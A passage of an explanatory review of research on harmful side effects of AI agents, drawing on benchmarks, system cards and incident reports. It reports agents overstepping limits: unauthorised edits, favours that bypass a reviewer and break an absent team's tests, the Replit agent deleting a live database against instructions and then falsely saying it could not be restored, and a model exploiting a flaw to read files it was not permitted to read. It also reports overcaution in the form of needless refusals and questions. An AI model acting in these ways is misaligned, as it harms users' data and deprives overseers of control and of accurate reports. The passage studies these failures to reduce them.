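| Claude Opus 5 | 97.3% | 56.2% | 41.1% |
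| GPT-5.5 Pro | 89.3% | 53.7% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.3% | 50.7% | 44.7% |

These rates are higher than ordinary use would produce, because the researchers chose tasks that cause trouble. They had AI models reword ordinary requests, up to five times each, until a weaker agent completed the task and caused harm. Of the 1,046 tasks this produced, they kept the 150 that AI judges rated highest. When people checked a sample of 25 tasks, they accepted 84 per cent as realistic requests with a correct test for a harm the user wouldn't expect. The results do show that stronger models still cause harm on tasks where weaker ones did.

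SABench also contains traps, but its tasks are closer to everyday office work. Eleven models reached the goal in 89.2 per cent of runs. Most unauthorised changes came from ambiguous requests, such as an instruction to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email when Alice had sent two emails with that subject. Every model was told to ask if a request was ambiguous, but in 38.8 per cent of the runs with ambiguous requests, the agent changed something without asking.

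When the request was clear, 4.1 per cent of successful runs included an unauthorised change. In one task, the user asked for a reply to a client's complaint, and four of the eleven models also added a comment to a linked support ticket. Many users would consider that comment harmless or even helpful.

Some models made far fewer unauthorised changes than others that succeeded about as often. DeepSeek V3.2 reached the goal in 87.6 per cent of runs and made unauthorised changes in 23.9 per cent, while GPT-5.4 reached it in 88.1 per cent and made such changes in 7.5 per cent. So an agent can succeed at this kind of work without causing side effects as often as DeepSeek V3.2 did.

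### Reports from developers and users

According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report that accompanied the model, GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks, including by taking actions nobody had asked for, though the rates were low. In another test, OpenAI placed a user's own changes and data where an agent might overwrite them. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.83 for leaving them alone, and GPT-5.5 scored 0.88. Both models scored only 0.44 for leaving them alone and also completing the task correctly.

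OpenAI also tested whether its models asked for confirmation when using a computer. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.98 for financial transactions, 0.99 for high-stakes messages and 0.93 for other actions. These scores are much better than the SABench results for ambiguous requests, possibly because it is easier for an agent to recognise that a payment needs confirmation than to notice that a request is ambiguous.

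Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions. For a later version, Mythos 5.1, it reported unwanted behaviour in fewer than 0.01 per cent of the responses it monitored, which could still mean up to 100 cases per million. Anthropic said the behaviour was aimed at completing the user's task, not at a separate goal. An outside tester also saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a security flaw to read files outside its permitted work area. Anthropic rated this incident as low severity.

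In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an agent from the coding company Replit and had told it to make no more changes. The agent deleted the application's live database anyway, then wrongly told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically keep development databases separate from live ones. This remedy puts live data out of the agent's reach, so it doesn't depend on the agent understanding why the data matters.

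### Favours that harm an absent team

*The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) studied side effects on people outside the conversation. In its benchmark, FavorBench, two agents, Alice and Bob, work on separate tasks in a shared collection of software files, and each may edit only those it owns. If Alice needs a change to one of Bob's files, she is supposed to ask a reviewer, who approves only changes that don't harm anyone else. After two tasks, the reviewer becomes unavailable for the next ten. Bob can still edit his own files, so he can do Alice a favour by making the change without review.

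Some tasks are designed so that the obvious change breaks an absent team's service, but there is always a safe change that would also meet Alice's need. The researchers run the absent team's tests afterwards, and count a favour as harmful if those tests fail and undoing the favour makes them pass.

Nobody told the agents to help each other, and they earned no points for doing so. They did at least one favour in 58.8 per cent of the task sequences, and 43.7 per cent of the favours in trap tasks were harmful. That harmful share was between 25 and 75 per cent for the GPT, DeepSeek and Gemini models, but at most 1.4 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5.5.

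In another experiment, which used the GPT model and only trap tasks, the researchers tested a penalty for favours that harmed the absent team. They also tested two kinds of feedback after each task. Basic feedback listed the files edited in the last round if anything had broken, while detailed feedback identified the change responsible. The last column gives the expected number of harmful favours per 100 tasks, calculated by multiplying the first two figures.

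| Condition | Tasks with a favour | Share of favours that did harm | Harmful favours per 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty or feedback | 77.5% | 43.9% | 34 |
| Penalty for harm | 70.5% | 24.1% | 17 |
| Basic feedback | 82.5% | 25.5% | 21 |
| Detailed feedback | 87.0% | 20.7% | 18 |

The penalty halved the number of harmful favours but reduced the total number by only about a tenth. This is encouraging for impact penalties, but it doesn't show that a value-agnostic one would work, because the researchers had already decided whose interests counted and written tests for them. A penalty on all changes to the files would have discouraged safe favours too.

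Detailed feedback worked about as well without making the agents less helpful. This supports the view that an AI can learn which effects matter, at least when someone can tell it what went wrong.

Choudhury and colleagues also tried written rules, on a mix of trap tasks and safe ones. Telling agents to send requests only to the reviewer reduced favours from 86 to 61 per cent of tasks. The harmful share hardly changed, from 44.7 to 44.4 per cent, because Bob could still see Alice's requests and act on them. Telling agents to edit only what their own task required eliminated favours. The file owners completed all their own tasks, but the agents that needed help completed none.

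### Teaching agents what their tools do

Kovalenko and Redchych tried to give small models a general understanding of side effects. They labelled every tool in EffectWorld with one of four effects. A "pure" tool only calculates something, a "read" tool looks at data, a "write" tool makes a change that someone can correct later, and a "destructive" tool does something irreversible. An agent must get the user's confirmation before using a destructive tool.

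The labels distinguish changes by whether anyone can undo them, which resembles the view that low impact means leaving options open. But the researchers had to judge what counts as undoing. Sending an email only adds a message to the mailbox, yet they label it destructive because the recipients will have read it.

Qwen3-4B, a model small enough to run on an ordinary computer, was fine-tuned on examples of correct behaviour in the simulated office. Before fine-tuning, it carried out 94 unconfirmed deletions and other irreversible actions in 498 office tasks. Afterwards it carried out none, and its success rate rose from 53 to 99 per cent.

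The online shop tested whether the lesson carried over to tools that never appeared in training. The table gives results for 547 shop tasks.

| Training | Tasks completed | Unconfirmed payments, cancellations and refunds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.4% | 7 |
| Correct examples, first version | 79.0% | 37 |
| Correct examples, improved version | 82.6% | 24 |
| Improved version, with effects in the tool descriptions | 83.9% | 19 |
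| Improved version, then pairs of good and bad actions | 67.1% | 5 |

Training made the agent better at shopping but less likely to ask before spending money. Kovalenko and Redchych conclude that the agent had linked asking for confirmation to the names of the office tools rather than to the idea of an irreversible action. When they included the effects in the tool descriptions and varied some of the names, the agent improved only slightly. This is the kind of failure Yudkowsky feared from a learned rule. Much larger models may generalise better, since they already know more about money and shops.

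Training on pairs of good and bad actions made the agent more careful, but it completed fewer tasks than it had before any training.

### Guardrails learned from past failures

Dai and Wang (2026), in *AgentGuard*, give an agent written rules instead of retraining it. They derived 15 rules from 461 records of coding agents' failures. Each rule specifies when it applies, what to avoid, any exceptions and what to do instead. For example, an agent fixing a bug mustn't change a failing test to make it pass, unless the user has asked it to correct the test. The same edit can therefore be acceptable or not depending on what the user wants, so simply comparing files couldn't replace the rule.

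Dai and Wang tested the rules with Claude Haiku 4.5 on 100 tasks, running each task three times with the rules and three times without. Every task included one step likely to cause trouble, such as an unsafe request or a missing file.

| Result | Without rules | With rules |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with abnormal behaviour | 69.0% | 26.7% |
| Runs with needless refusal | 0% | 19.3% |
| Runs that completed all the legitimate work | 49.0% | 42.0% |
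| Fully successful runs | 21.7% | 35.0% |

Abnormal behaviour includes false reports and poor recovery from errors as well as unrequested changes, so not all of the improvement concerns side effects.

Three reviewers also judged how the rules had affected each of the 300 runs that used them. They classed the effect as beneficial in 129 runs, neutral in 139 and adverse in 32. Here "neutral" means that the rules made no difference the reviewers could identify, not that the agent's changes to the files were morally neutral. In 29 of the 129 beneficial runs, the agent still left some harmless work undone.

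### The opposite fault

An agent can also avoid side effects by refusing to act or by asking about everything. In AgentGuard, needless refusals often happened when a rule correctly stopped one step and the agent then abandoned other work it could have finished safely.

Training can cause a more extreme version of this. Kovalenko and Redchych replaced a tenth of their office training tasks with ones in which the necessary tool was missing and the correct response was to decline. After this training, a small model called Falcon3-3B almost stopped acting in the shop. Its average number of tool calls per task fell from 6.20 to 0.01, and its success rate fell from 35.4 to 17.4 per cent. It had no safety violations, as one would expect given how rarely it acted.

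Among the models tested on SABench, Gemini 3.1 Pro made the fewest unauthorised changes, in 5.5 per cent of runs, but it also asked unnecessary questions in 17.3 per cent of clear tasks. Gemini 3 Flash asked unnecessary questions in only 2.6 per cent of clear tasks but made unauthorised changes in 12.4 per cent of runs. Whether the extra questions are worthwhile depends on how harmful a mistake would be.

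The SABench researchers also tested two extra instructions on 115 of the riskier tasks. "Confirm" told the agent to stop and ask before contacting anyone outside the organisation or changing something the user hadn't named. "Preview" told it to list all its intended changes before making them.

| Model | Unauthorised changes: no extra instruction | Preview | Confirm | Goal reached: no extra instruction | Preview | Confirm |
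|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 18.3% | 13.0% | 5.2% | 95.7% | 91.3% | 79.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 25.2% | 20.0% | 12.2% | 93.9% | 87.0% | 80.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 24.3% | 13.0% | 7.0% | 97.4% | 95.7% | 84.3% |

Asking for confirmation cut unauthorised changes by more than half for every model, but the agents reached the goal less often. The test probably overstates this drop, because it scores the agent's first decision and nobody answers the agent's questions. In an office, the user could say yes and the agent would carry on. But the test also doesn't measure the time people would spend answering, or the risk that they would start approving everything without reading it.

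### Repairing the damage

When an agent has already done harm, it has to decide what to undo. People often disagree about what they want in this situation, but participants in *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* tended to prefer fast, narrowly targeted repairs, even if these were less thorough or did less to prevent the problem from happening again. Their priorities also varied with the situation. In mental health services, for instance, they gave more weight to communication and to respecting the user's choices.

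An agent that only tried to restore the original state as completely as possible would often choose a different repair. The researchers trained a small model on people's choices and used it to select among an agent's recovery plans. In 50 staged incidents, such as an agent posting confidential employee data in a public channel, they estimated that people would prefer the selected repair to the unaided agent's repair 67 per cent of the time.

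Repairs can also cause side effects. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tests what agents do when someone falsely accuses them of a mistake. The harmful responses it tests for include restoring an older, faulty version of a file and changing a correct delivery address. In one scenario, the agent can delete a valid reminder and then announce a cancellation that never happened. The ability to undo an action is therefore useful only if the agent can tell whether the action was wrong.

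### Ignorance, poor foresight or recklessness?

An agent may cause a harmful side effect because it doesn't know that the effect matters, because it doesn't foresee the effect, or because it goes ahead despite knowing both. The computer's final state doesn't show which cause was responsible, since a deleted file looks the same in each case, but some of the experiments give clues.

Many deletions during tidying most likely happen because the agent doesn't know which files matter. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) sorts the harmless-sounding instructions that led agents to do damage. In 22.9 per cent of them, the wording emphasised a clean, tidy or minimal result, and agents treated original files and backups as clutter. The agents deleted these files deliberately, as a way of tidying, but wrongly assumed that nobody needed them. An impact measure that counted lost files could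 prevent some of these deletions, but to tidy safely an agent would have to know which files people want to keep.

Poor foresight is a better explanation for the harmful favours. By default, nobody told the agents in FavorBench that they had harmed the absent team. When they got this feedback, they did less harm and more favours, which suggests that they hadn't realised what their changes would break. But Claude Sonnet 5.5 almost always avoided the harm without feedback, so it was possible to foresee. *LatentRiskBench* (2026) focuses on this kind of failure, with tasks where the last action looks harmless until one works out the state of the whole system.

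The agents also showed some disregard for instructions in doing these favours, because they knew they were supposed to go through the reviewer. They may have realised they were breaking a rule without foreseeing that anyone would suffer.

Other cases look more like recklessness. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic uses "reckless" for actions that ignore common-sense or explicit safety constraints. The Replit agent's deletion fits this description because Lemkin had told it to stop making changes. *SEAM*'s finding that models may recognise a danger and still proceed also suggests recklessness.

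In SABench, an extra instruction to list planned changes first reduced unauthorised changes much less than an instruction to stop and ask, and the reduction from listing was statistically significant for only one of the three models. If agents mainly failed to foresee their own changes, listing them should have solved most of the problem. So in office work, agents often seem to know what they are about to change and do it anyway. They may not realise that the user would object, or they may give too little weight to that possibility. The success of the instruction to ask doesn't show which explanation is right, because an agent can follow a rule about outside emails without understanding why they matter.

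For office agents, reliably stopping to ask would probably prevent more side effects than better prediction would. Prediction matters more in shared software, where one team's edit can break another team's service. Developers can improve it by running the other team's tests before the agent's change takes effect, provided that team has written tests for what it cares about.
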